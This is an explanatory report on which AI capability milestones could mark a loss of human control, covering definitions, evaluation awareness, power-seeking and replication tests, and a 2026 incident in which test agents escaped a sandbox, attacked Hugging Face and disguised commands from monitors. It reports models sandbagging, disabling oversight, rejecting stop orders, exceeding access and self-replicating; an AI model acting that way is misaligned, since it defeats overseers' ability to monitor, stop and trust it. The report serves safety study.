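# Which AI capability milestones mark the point where human control could be lost

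## What losing control means and why forecasters want a milestone for it

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear path to regaining it. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with guidance from more than 100 experts, traces this long-standing worry to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (systems such as chatbots and coding agents that can do many kinds of task) now lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess.

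Forecasters and AI companies have proposed different milestones for when humans might lose control of AI. Some watch for AI that can evade its overseers or copy itself onto computers its developer does not own. Others watch for AI that can do AI research unaided, overpower human institutions, or keep factories and power stations running without people. Experts disagree about whether any of this would lead to catastrophe. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

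### What counts as losing control

Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for severe cases, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities from an international meeting of AI scientists, similarly describes AI operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The EU Code sets a much lower threshold, covering risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

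Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research used a real case to show that the gap matters in practice. A coding agent wiped a production database after its user had explicitly told it to change nothing. Read literally, the Code would count this as loss of control, because nobody could reliably direct the agent. Under the international report's definition it was an ordinary malfunction, because people regained control without difficulty. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to cover incidents of such low severity, since the Code applies the label "systemic risk" only to harms with a significant impact on the EU market.

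They also noticed that the 2025 edition of the international report, which used only the phrase "no clear path" back, left it unclear whether loss of control includes cases where recovery is possible but very expensive. The 2026 edition includes them. Writers still differ on how capable the AI must be. Some think control is at risk only from AI more intelligent than people, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

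Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most of this literature never defines control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupts the things they depend on. Control also comes in levels and belongs to particular people or organizations, so a firm can lose control of its own ordering system while the country's food supply stays secure. This definition describes control well but is little help in dating its loss, because by that definition the potential for losing control has existed for a long time.

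Control is also distinct from alignment, which means that a system pursues the objectives its developers intend. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that alignment is sufficient for control but not necessary, since developers might control an unaligned system with strong enough safeguards.

People can lose control of AI in two ways. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine measures meant to constrain them, for instance by hiding what they do or resisting shutdown. In passive loss, people hand over decisions to AI, because competitors are doing so or because they trust the results, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Bengio and colleagues' chapter and Uuk and colleagues' review both cover only active loss, so the best-known assessments leave passive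 loss mostly unexamined.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) instead divides loss of control into adversarial and accidental. The accidental category includes overdependence on AI, but also cases such as many AI agents competing for energy or financial liquidity and draining it before anyone can step in. That example fits awkwardly under either "active" or "passive" loss, because nobody deliberately surrendered a decision and no system tried to defeat its overseers. The paper recommends circuit breakers for accidents and escalating force against an adversary.

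### Three degrees of loss

Early writing on AI safety treated loss of control as a threshold that a system either crosses or does not. More recent work treats it as a matter of degree, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), where one AI policy practitioner calls the concept "poorly defined to date". Stix and colleagues offer the most developed scale, which rates events by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has started).

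| Degree | Severity and persistence | Boundary | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion in losses | A coding agent deletes a database |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult and costly to contain but possible | Between the other two | An AI locks administrators out of critical infrastructure; people pull it offline and recover slowly |
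| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent | Existential catastrophe | Human extinction |

To build the scale, Stix and colleagues read 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 contained enough detail to estimate the economic damage. Eight of these fell into the bounded category and four into the strict one. The least damaging came to roughly $30 billion, far above the cutoff for deviation, which they took from a US government threshold for national-level events and adjusted for inflation. They conclude that deviation does not really belong under loss of control, though some deviations may serve as early warnings.

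Stix and colleagues used a single economic estimate for each scenario on both axes, so their plot cannot separate a huge but brief disaster from a minor nuisance that nobody can stop. This weakness matters for milestones because an AI that had copied itself across the internet but was doing very little damage would be such a nuisance, and most people would want to know about it. The labels are also less settled than they appear in the table. Uuk and colleagues summarise bounded loss as high severity with *low* persistence, whereas Stix and colleagues describe it as events that are difficult to contain.

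### The point of no return

Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" because people may already be on a path towards a severe loss before any damage appears, and may be unable to say when they lost control. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, bases an argument on the same difficulty in *The date of AI Takeover*. Someone planning a career, and choosing between a project that will produce results in two years and one that will take fifteen, wants to know when it will be too late to help. Kokotajlo thinks the date that matters is the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to reduce the risk, rather than the day AI takes political control of the world. That point may come years before any visible takeover, and also before the surge in world economic output that forecasters often use as a marker.

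He gives three examples:

- A developer has a superhuman AI safely confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Rivals will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to persuade them otherwise. The conquest might take years, yet the outcome no longer depends on anything people do.
- Many weaker AI systems have spread through the economy. Their abilities improve faster than the techniques for keeping them safe, and they earn so much money that every attempt to slow down meets overwhelming political opposition.
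- AI is unimpressive except at persuasion, and persuasion tools have so damaged public reasoning that no company or government will take the risk seriously.

The persuasion example is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that the danger begins at a single level of ability. The AI in it could not take over anything, but people have already lost the capacity to respond by the time a more capable system takes over. In support, Kokotajlo cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues for focusing on when people can still act rather than when the catastrophe happens.

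An invented timeline shows how far apart the dates can be. In January 2031 a developer lets its AI agents do most of its research, and its staff review a small sample of the agents' work. During 2032, electricity companies and ports in a dozen countries hand scheduling and repairs to the agents and dismiss the crews who did this work. In March 2033 an internal audit finds that the agents behave well only when they detect monitoring, and nobody knows how to fix this. The government considers a recall but drops the idea after learning that the grid would be down for two months without the agents and that two foreign rivals are about to release equivalents. Four prosperous years follow. In June 2037 the agents lock out the remaining operators and ignore every order to shut down.

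In this story, the visible takeover happens in June 2037, but the point of no return was March 2033, or possibly sometime in 2032, when the last utility laid off the workers who could run the grid by hand. A forecaster watching for the takeover would have noticed the loss of control at least four years late.

Nobody can observe a point of no return directly, because it depends on what people could have done but did not. It also depends on whose influence is being considered. Kokotajlo defines it by the influence of those working to reduce AI risk, but a government might still have options after a group of researchers had run out of them. He also concedes that influence may be lost gradually over several years, and that the loss may have already begun. The point of no return is therefore probably the right thing to forecast but close to useless as something to watch for, so forecasters need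 visible milestones to stand in for it.

### Ability, propensity and opportunity

Most proposed milestones are levels of ability, but ability alone does not cause active loss of control. Bengio and colleagues identify three factors that would all have to be present. A system must be able to undermine human control. It must have a propensity, or tendency, to do so against its developers' wishes, whether because its training went wrong or because somebody instructed it to. And people must deploy it where it has, or can gain, the opportunity.

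Opportunity consists mainly of access and permissions. Access is what a system can reach, such as the internet or a cloud computing account. Permissions are what its operators authorise it to do there. An agent may be able to read a social media site but lack permission to post. A customer-service chatbot with every skill needed to copy itself cannot spread to another computer if it has no access to one.

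Laboratory experiments often supply some of these factors artificially. In one that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. The models had the ability, but the researchers had built the opportunity and given an instruction that pushed the models towards using it. A capability milestone therefore marks where control *could* be lost, since whether it is lost depends on the other two factors.

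They are not fully independent of ability, however. Stix and colleagues warn that a sufficiently advanced system might persuade its users to grant it more access, or find a way around the restrictions. Tight permissions would then offer less protection as ability grew. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has or could obtain everything it needs to cause a loss of control. Either misalignment or a malfunction could then trigger that loss, so even solving alignment would not make the situation safe. They argue on theoretical grounds, without giving probabilities, that most paths from this state end in loss of control.

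Passive loss works differently. It needs no propensity to undermine anyone, only useful systems and people who keep handing them decisions.

Forecasters concentrate on ability, even though it is only one factor, probably because it can be scored and the other factors are harder to track. A developer can change a system's propensities with further training, and models now regularly detect when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less informative. Opportunity depends on deployment choices by a very large number of companies and governments.

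Stix and colleagues are sceptical that this is good enough. Researchers have not agreed on which abilities would suffice for loss of control, what smaller skills make up each one, what level of each is dangerous, or how to account for several moderate abilities in combination. Bengio and colleagues also report a lack of agreed thresholds. In February 2026, they judged that systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but at levels too low to enable loss of control.

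The evidence for such judgements is thin. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties, including deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication (an AI system copying itself onto computing resources it has obtained and keeping the copies running without help). They rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. This grade reflects the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. No study showed convincingly that its results would carry over to real deployment. Part of that gap may be permanent, because no responsible laboratory will let a model escape to test whether it can. The systems under review also dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so a low grade is weak evidence about newer ones.

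### What a useful milestone must do

A milestone must be observable, come early enough for people to act, and have a causal connection to the loss of control. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) listed candidate criteria for "tripwires", which are levels of ability that would trigger safeguards a developer had promised in advance. The first criterion, a version of the causal requirement, is that a good tripwire is linked to a plausible threat model, meaning an account of how the harm would come about.

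A milestone that passes one test may fail another. In the invented timeline, the lockout of June 2037 is easy to observe and very closely connected to the loss of control, but it comes far too late. The agents' growing share of grid maintenance is observable and early, but many countries might reach the same share without harm. The audit of 2033 has a strong causal link to the loss, but outsiders can't observe it unless the company tells them. An earlier milestone is also not always better. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too soon can entrench measures that do not work, and Stix and colleagues worry about raising false alarms.

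The causal test requires some view of what keeps people in control now. Chin and colleagues name four requirements: the ability to set and revise goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity and speed to deal with whatever gets in the way, and sufficient agreement between the goals of the parts and those of the whole. Applied to AI, and with economic dependence added, this suggests that human control rests on five things:

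- Seeing what AI systems do. AI that can evade oversight removes this.
- Stopping them. A developer can switch off a system on its own computers, but perhaps not one that has copied itself elsewhere.
- Keeping pace with them, which becomes harder if AI systems carry out AI research faster than people can check it.
- Being stronger than them. This ends with AI able to seize power despite resistance.
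- Being needed by them. AI systems that depend on people to run power stations and make chips cannot do without those people, and that stays true until machines can run an industrial base alone.

These can fail at different times and in a different order. A company that can no longer tell what its agents are doing may still be able to cut their power, and a government that can do neither still has some leverage while the machines need people to repair them.

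## The component abilities that loss of control would require

For active loss of control to occur, an AI system would have to plan, avoid detection and keep running after people tried to stop it. Several expert groups have listed the abilities involved. Bengio and colleagues give seven in the international report and say the list is not exhaustive. Researchers at AI Risk Explorer listed five, which *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) cites as background to an experiment. The AI scientists who met in Singapore in May 2026 named six.

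| Ability | Meaning, with an everyday example | Bengio and colleagues | AI Risk Explorer | Singapore meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Pursuing a goal through many steps despite obstacles, as when a travel agent rebooks a family after a cancelled flight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs in others, as when a builder says that unchecked wiring has passed inspection | Yes | Yes | |
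| Situational awareness | Using information about oneself and one's circumstances, as when a cook realises that a diner is a food critic | Yes | Yes | |
| Autonomous replication | Making copies that survive unaided, as when a weed spreads to the garden next door | Yes | Yes | |
| Oversight evasion | Getting around monitoring or disabling it, as when a night guard switches off a camera before a nap | Yes | | Yes |
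| Persuasion | Convincing people to do or believe something, as when a salesman talks a buyer into an extended warranty | Yes | | Yes |
| AI research | Improving AI systems, as when a toolmaker builds a better lathe and uses it to make the next one | | Yes | Yes |
| Theory of mind | Inferring what others believe and want, as when a waiter senses that a couple would like to be left alone | Yes | | |
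| Acquiring resources | Earning or seizing money and computing power, as when a tenant takes in lodgers to pay for a second flat | | | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Breaking into computers, as when a burglar tries every window until one opens | | | Yes |

Only agency is on all three lists. Some of the disagreement is probably about labels, since deceiving an overseer is also a way of evading oversight, and a system that copies itself needs computing power to run the copies. The disagreement about AI research is more substantial, because skill at it could make a system better at everything else in the table, even though it isn't itself a means of escape. Stix and colleagues found it in both the 2025 edition of the international report and the EU Code, but the table in the 2026 edition omits it.

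Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, track behaviours instead of abilities. Their seven indicators include deception, gradual drift in a model's behaviour, and goal misgeneralisation, in which a model competently pursues an aim that worked in training but is wrong for a new situation. A list of abilities would miss drift and goal misgeneralisation because they are not skills.

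### Why a limit on each ability is not enough

Stix and colleagues found a lack of agreement about these abilities, which makes it hard to turn such lists into reliable thresholds. For example, researchers dispute whether a system would have to copy itself for the risks grouped under autonomous replication to arise. The categories also change. Google DeepMind first grouped deceptive alignment (appearing to share the developers' aims while hiding different ones) with other forms of deception and persuasion, but later gave it its own category.

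Some companies have set thresholds for AI research or deceptive alignment, but they use different proxies. Stix and colleagues note that none of these companies defines its threshold in terms of loss of control.

Agreement on all of this would still leave the problem of abilities in combination, because thresholds usually apply to one ability at a time.

Suppose a developer tests an AI bookkeeper on two abilities: making unauthorised payments and hiding them from auditors. The developer will withhold the product if it succeeds at either in at least 50% of attempts. It scores 40% on both, so it goes on sale. The ability to make the payments would do little lasting damage alone, because auditors would find and reverse every transfer, and the ability to hide them would do none without payments to hide. With both, the bookkeeper gets an unauthorised payment past the auditors in 16% of attempts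 (0.4 × 0.4), assuming success at one is independent of success at the other. If twenty firms install it and it makes one attempt at each firm, there is a 97% chance that at least one payment goes through unnoticed.

Lowering the limits does not really solve this. A bookkeeper with the same payment skill but only a 5% success rate at concealment would succeed undetected in 2% of its attempts, so the level at which one skill becomes dangerous depends on the other. The ten abilities in the table form 45 pairs and more than a thousand combinations of two or more, far too many for a developer to set a limit for each.

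Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take combinations into account. On their warning scale of 0 to 5, three or more indicators in a single case are one sign of level 4. But these indicators are behaviours that have already occurred, so counting them gives people less time to respond than a reliable limit on abilities would.

### When a model recognises the test

A threshold also works only if test scores reflect what a system can do. They may not if the model has evaluation awareness, a form of situational awareness that lets it recognise when it is being tested. Such a model could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. If the limit is 50% and the model scores 30%, the developer cannot tell whether 30% is the best it can do or whether it could have scored 60%.

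Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment. Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it has detected that nothing there has real consequences.

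Recognising a test makes a model's score wrong only if the model also acts differently as a result, but evaluators already treat such recognition as a serious problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

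Published rates vary enormously depending on whether researchers ask a model directly, count what it states unprompted, or examine its internal activity.

Li and colleagues tested whether models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models up to five closed questions about each one. They scored the answers by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect discrimination. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. A score of 0.89 means the model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation about 89% of the time. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. The top score on a 2025 benchmark with 1,000 transcripts and nine models was 0.83, but the two collections differ too much for a direct comparison.

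These scores measure how well models can answer the question when asked, not how often they consider it unprompted. Some of the skill may also be sensitivity to style. In a separate experiment on transcripts of real use, Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in the ratings depended on which model had written the replies.

Unprompted statements are easier to interpret but much less complete. Li and colleagues gather two rates from 2025:

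- Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs designed to detect scheming, the covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend.
- Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training.

More recently, Anthropic described the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 as significantly higher than in earlier models. Even measurements of this kind can conflict. According to *Claude Opus 4.8: The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety documentation, Opus 4.8 stated awareness more often than its recent predecessors by one measure and less often by another, and Anthropic seemed confident that the second measure was wrong.

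All these figures are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without stating it. Models that do not write out their reasoning state that they recognise a test less than 1% of the time, but Li and colleagues see no obvious sign in these models' behaviour that they are unaware of being tested.

Researchers use probes to look past a model's statements. Probes are simple statistical classifiers applied to the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reported that models represent tests and real use differently, and that they may easily identify current deception tests as artificial.

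Heidari and colleagues compared probes for test awareness with models' own statements of it, using six models whose internals are public. They tested each probe on 100 prompts from real conversations and 100 from an honesty benchmark, and all six probes reached an AUROC above 0.7 at the model's best layer. Another AI then graded 3,000 responses from each model for stated awareness and found none in 93.9% to 99.8% of them, depending on the model. Probe scores did not reliably predict which prompts would lead a model to state awareness. The correlation was below 0.19 for every model, and for four of the six it was no better than that of a randomly chosen direction inside the model.

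The probe is probably detecting wording in part, rather than any recognition of a test, because benchmark questions read differently from ordinary chat. But its signal has at least some connection to what the models go on to write. When Heidari and colleagues artificially pushed the internal activity of four of the models towards the test-like side, average stated awareness rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

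*Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, contains a similar comparison for a leading commercial model. It breaks down the turns in Anthropic's behavioural tests as follows:

| Evidence of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Internal signal unclear | 9.4% |
| Internal signal only | 6.5% |
| Statement only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

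So in roughly 96% of the turns with a clear internal signal, the model did not say that it might be in a test. According to the summary, the model internally considered this possibility in about 29% of whole transcripts. Anthropic judged this rate low enough that, together with its other evidence, it was reasonably confident it understood the model's behaviour in unusual cases. Anthropic says that in the later Mythos 5 such suspicion occurs at significant rates and is "not always verbalized".

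thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes an Anthropic experiment in which damping the model's internal signal that it was being tested made it modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions. Most other results barely changed. Ordinary tests may therefore make the model look slightly safer than it is. Anthropic also offers an innocent explanation. Suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots attempts at misuse, in which case the same suspicion would protect it in real use. Either way, the experiment measured willingness to misbehave, so it does not show that the model was hiding an ability.

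### Whether models use these abilities unprompted

AI Risk Explorer pairs its five abilities with five propensities, including power-seeking. Azarm and colleagues define power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. To measure it, they put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux server and gave each sequences of ten maintenance tasks, for a total of 2,800. In the instructions for some runs, they threatened the model with termination for poor results, and in some they warned it that reviewers would look for shortcuts.

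An AI judge flagged 51 tasks (1.82%) as power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed on 40 of them. Corrected rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini figure may overstate the problem, because the model tended to treat the visible queue of upcoming tasks as permission to start on them, which Azarm and colleagues attribute more to confusion than to strategy. The threat of termination on its own did not raise the rate, which was 1% with the threat and 2% without it. The rate was 8.7% when a model needed 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% when it needed five or fewer.

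Azarm and colleagues recorded resistance to goal modification separately from the headline score, and the numbers there were larger. During some runs, they sent a security alert ordering the model to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. The alerts carried the correct code but arrived as ordinary user messages, and the models treated them as possible fraud, as a careful employee might have done. Still, operators need a system to obey a genuine order to stop, and in that respect these refusals seem more worrying than the power-seeking rate.

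The low rate is only partly reassuring. The judge caught all 40 runs in which the researchers explicitly told a model to seek power, so it can detect blatant cases. But the reviewers examined only a sample of the unflagged tasks and assumed that the rest were harmless too. Every run also used the same tasks in the same order, and none lasted long enough to resemble weeks of real operation. To guard against evaluation awareness, Azarm and colleagues made the server realistic and looked for signs of awareness in the models' written reasoning, but the Mythos Preview figures suggest that most of this awareness can be absent from written reasoning.

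### From a component to the whole

A high score on one of these tests is evidence about one component ability. Loss of control would require a system to use several abilities in sequence, over long periods and in the real world, which is partly why Bengio and colleagues judged that systems fell short in February 2026. When models showed rudimentary versions of these abilities in the laboratory, they typically failed in basic ways or people detected them. The scientists from the Singapore meeting also described such demonstrations in July as early evidence about particular abilities, not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

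A system can perform well at each stage of a plan and still be unlikely to complete the whole plan, but its chances rise quickly as its reliability at each stage improves. Suppose a plan has six stages, all of which must succeed. A system that completes each stage 80% of the time will complete the plan only 26% of the time. If its reliability at each stage rises to 95%, it will complete the plan 74% of the time, nearly three times as often. A system that could retry failed stages would do better still.

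## AI that can copy itself and survive outside its developer's control

Once an AI system has copied itself onto other people's machines, switching off the original leaves the copies running. Someone then has to find every copy and get each machine's owner to remove it, perhaps in dozens of countries. Some researchers have therefore proposed autonomous replication as a red line that no AI system should cross.

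The harm would depend on what the copies do. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, built a set of replication tests called *RepliBench*. The *RepliBench* paper describes outcomes ranging from a minor annoyance, like an especially stubborn spam bot, to costly cyberattacks, and warns that replication may be especially difficult to reverse.

### The stages, and who could intervene

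A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, together with the software that runs it. To replicate, a system has to get hold of that file, start it on other machines and keep it running there. To become a lasting problem, it also has to make new copies at least as fast as people remove them.

| Stage | What the system must do | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain resources | Get money or computing power for the copies | Banks and cloud companies that check who their customers are |
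| Copy the model | Get the weights out and start them elsewhere | The developer, which guards the weights |
| Persist | Keep access to the new machines and avoid discovery | The machines' owners, security companies and police |
| Grow | Add copies faster than people remove them | Many owners and governments acting together |

The developer has the most power before the weights leave its systems, because after that it can't act alone and depends on others. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) therefore urge governments to strengthen the security that protects model weights. Better security doesn't help with open-weight models, which anyone can download. For those models, the remaining barriers to surviving independently are the need for money and hardware and the risk of discovery.

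### What the tests have measured

RepliBench has 20 families of tasks. In one, an agent must open an account with a cloud computing company. In another, it must install a copy of itself on a network of machines, and the copy must then do the same. AISI ran the tasks in a sealed environment and simulated outside services, such as payment processors, where it could.

The best of the seven models AISI tested scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9. The scoring was lenient because a model passed if any one of ten attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts would pass about 52% of the time. This measure is fair for a system that can retry freely, but a failed attempt on a real bank or data centre may alert someone.

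Every model failed a simulated version of the identity checks banks use, and models struggled to set up copies that would keep running. Some failures were poor evidence about ability because the models claimed to have finished tasks they had not begun, or refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated.

AISI later tracked progress on 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access. AISI judged the models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where a system must complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI also had no evidence of a model trying to replicate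 unprompted. Those judgements cover models released up to October 2025.

AISI designed RepliBench mainly to rule out self-replication, since a model that fails at a component of replication probably cannot replicate. High scores on separate components are weaker evidence that a model can replicate, so the tests become less informative as scores rise.

In May 2026 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, published an experiment in which an agent had to break into another computer, install a model there along with its own instructions, and start it running. The new copy could then attack a further machine. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Claude Opus 4, released a year earlier, succeeded in about 5%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Min (2026) reported in *AI models can hack computers and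 self-replicate onto new machines* that the experiment was the first known demonstration of its kind.

The setup was easier than a real escape. Palisade Research made the target systems vulnerable on purpose and told the agents to replicate, so the results measure ability to replicate rather than inclination to do so. The Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights, so they installed Qwen, an open-weight model, instead of copying themselves. The most capable agent in the experiment therefore left behind a weaker successor. Qwen models did copy themselves, but success rates were only 6–19% for a large version and 33% for a smaller one that ran on a single data-centre chip. At 33%, a copy needs about three attempts on average to produce another, and each failure gives the system's owner another chance to notice.

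Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using such agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI escaping human control. The two worries overlap, because criminals could supply the money and hardware that a rogue system would find hard to get.

### Whether the copies could last

An AI that has copied itself once has only begun to escape human control. Its copies need chips and electricity, so they must earn or steal money to pay for them, or run on hacked machines whose owners don't notice. The largest models each need several expensive chips, which makes them harder to hide than ordinary malicious software. Smaller models are easier to hide but less capable. Developers also keep producing better models, which defenders can use to hunt for escaped copies of older ones.

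Whether the copies survive depends on how fast they multiply compared with how fast people remove them. Suppose 100 copies are running and earn enough money to increase their number by 25% a month if nobody interferes. If people remove 10% of the copies each month, about 410 will be running after a year. If they remove 30%, about 20 will be left, and if they remove 20%, the number will stay at 100.

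Even at 30%, defenders would need nearly three years to get down to the last copy. They might go faster, because a pattern that exposes one copy may expose many others. They might also slow down as they run out of copies that are easy to find.

Removal could also cost more than people are willing to pay. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered three last resorts against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and posed an imminent catastrophic threat:

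- an electromagnetic pulse at high altitude, to destroy electronics
- a shutdown of the global internet
- specialised AI that would hunt the rogue system down

All three had an uncertain chance of success and could do serious collateral damage. No government would consider an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown against copies that only sent spam. A population of copies that did little harm might therefore survive because removing all of them would not be worth the collateral damage, and it would still be there if the copies later obtained a better model.

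Replication alone probably would not end human control, but it would take away the easiest remedy. For control to be lost, the copies would also have to spread faster than people could remove them, or become so hard to remove that people gave up. A high score on a replication test does not show that either would happen.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August, describe the incident. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and two of its investigators worked with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

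The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each had to use a particular software weakness to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident came from those 198. The company had not given the agents internet access and meant them to work separately, but they all used the same internal service to install software. Agents that were stuck discovered that they could use this service to leave one another messages and to reach the internet.

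By METR's count, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided the work, and one agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Most recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. A few refused, and OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

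By then the agents knew how to produce the flags. They believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them, and they hoped to find clues about the scorer on Hugging Face. METR thinks this was a stronger motive than stealing answers, whereas OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. The scorer did not check how the flags were obtained, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

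On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test, not to survive or spread. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its technical post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But some of the behaviour went beyond the test. OpenAI found that certain agents were no longer reasoning about their own tasks and had begun collecting access and credentials for the group's general use, the kind of drift people who worry about power-seeking expect.

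Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did, cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement, without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The attack had started to fade before the cut-off because many agents' runs ended around the start of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator METR identified. METR does not know why they ended.

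Other agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. On 19 July a security alert flagged unusual activity, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs. The next day it linked the activity to Hugging Face.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to catch this. In late May, one of its teams noticed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not grasp what this meant. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents crashed the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which incidentally wiped the messages. On 8 July, the date OpenAI's timeline gives for the rebuilt service, agents regained internet access and set up a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

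OpenAI did not run its monitors on these tests, but it says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI has used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour.

Future agents may also be harder to monitor. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, agents disguised some of their actions, so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. These disguises were small trials meant to fool the scorer, but they altered the same records that human investigators had to rely on.

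### Why access is not independence

This incident was a deviation, the lowest degree on Stix and colleagues' scale, because people regained control and nothing OpenAI or METR reported suggests losses near the upper boundary. But "easy to contain" is a generous description of a breakout that lasted eleven days before OpenAI began to stop it.

The agents gained extensive unauthorised access, including to dozens of Hugging Face servers, but they never became independent of OpenAI. They could run commands on those servers, but the models that chose the commands stayed on OpenAI's machines, so an agent stopped working when OpenAI stopped its run. In its summary, OpenAI mentions no agent that copied its own weights to an outside computer. In terms of the stages above, the agents had seized some computing power but had not copied the model, so there was no surviving population to track down.

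The incident did show a limited form of persistence. The message board preserved the agents' discoveries, and one long-running coordinator was the designated successor to the agent that founded the board. A project could therefore outlast the agents that began it as long as OpenAI kept launching new ones, so stopping a single agent would have achieved very little.

Independent evidence is weakest for the most relevant event, the compromise of OpenAI's own cluster. METR's investigation did not cover it because OpenAI set the review period to end on 13 July, before the compromise. METR also could not run the model mainly responsible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has argued a thorough investigation needs that kind of access.

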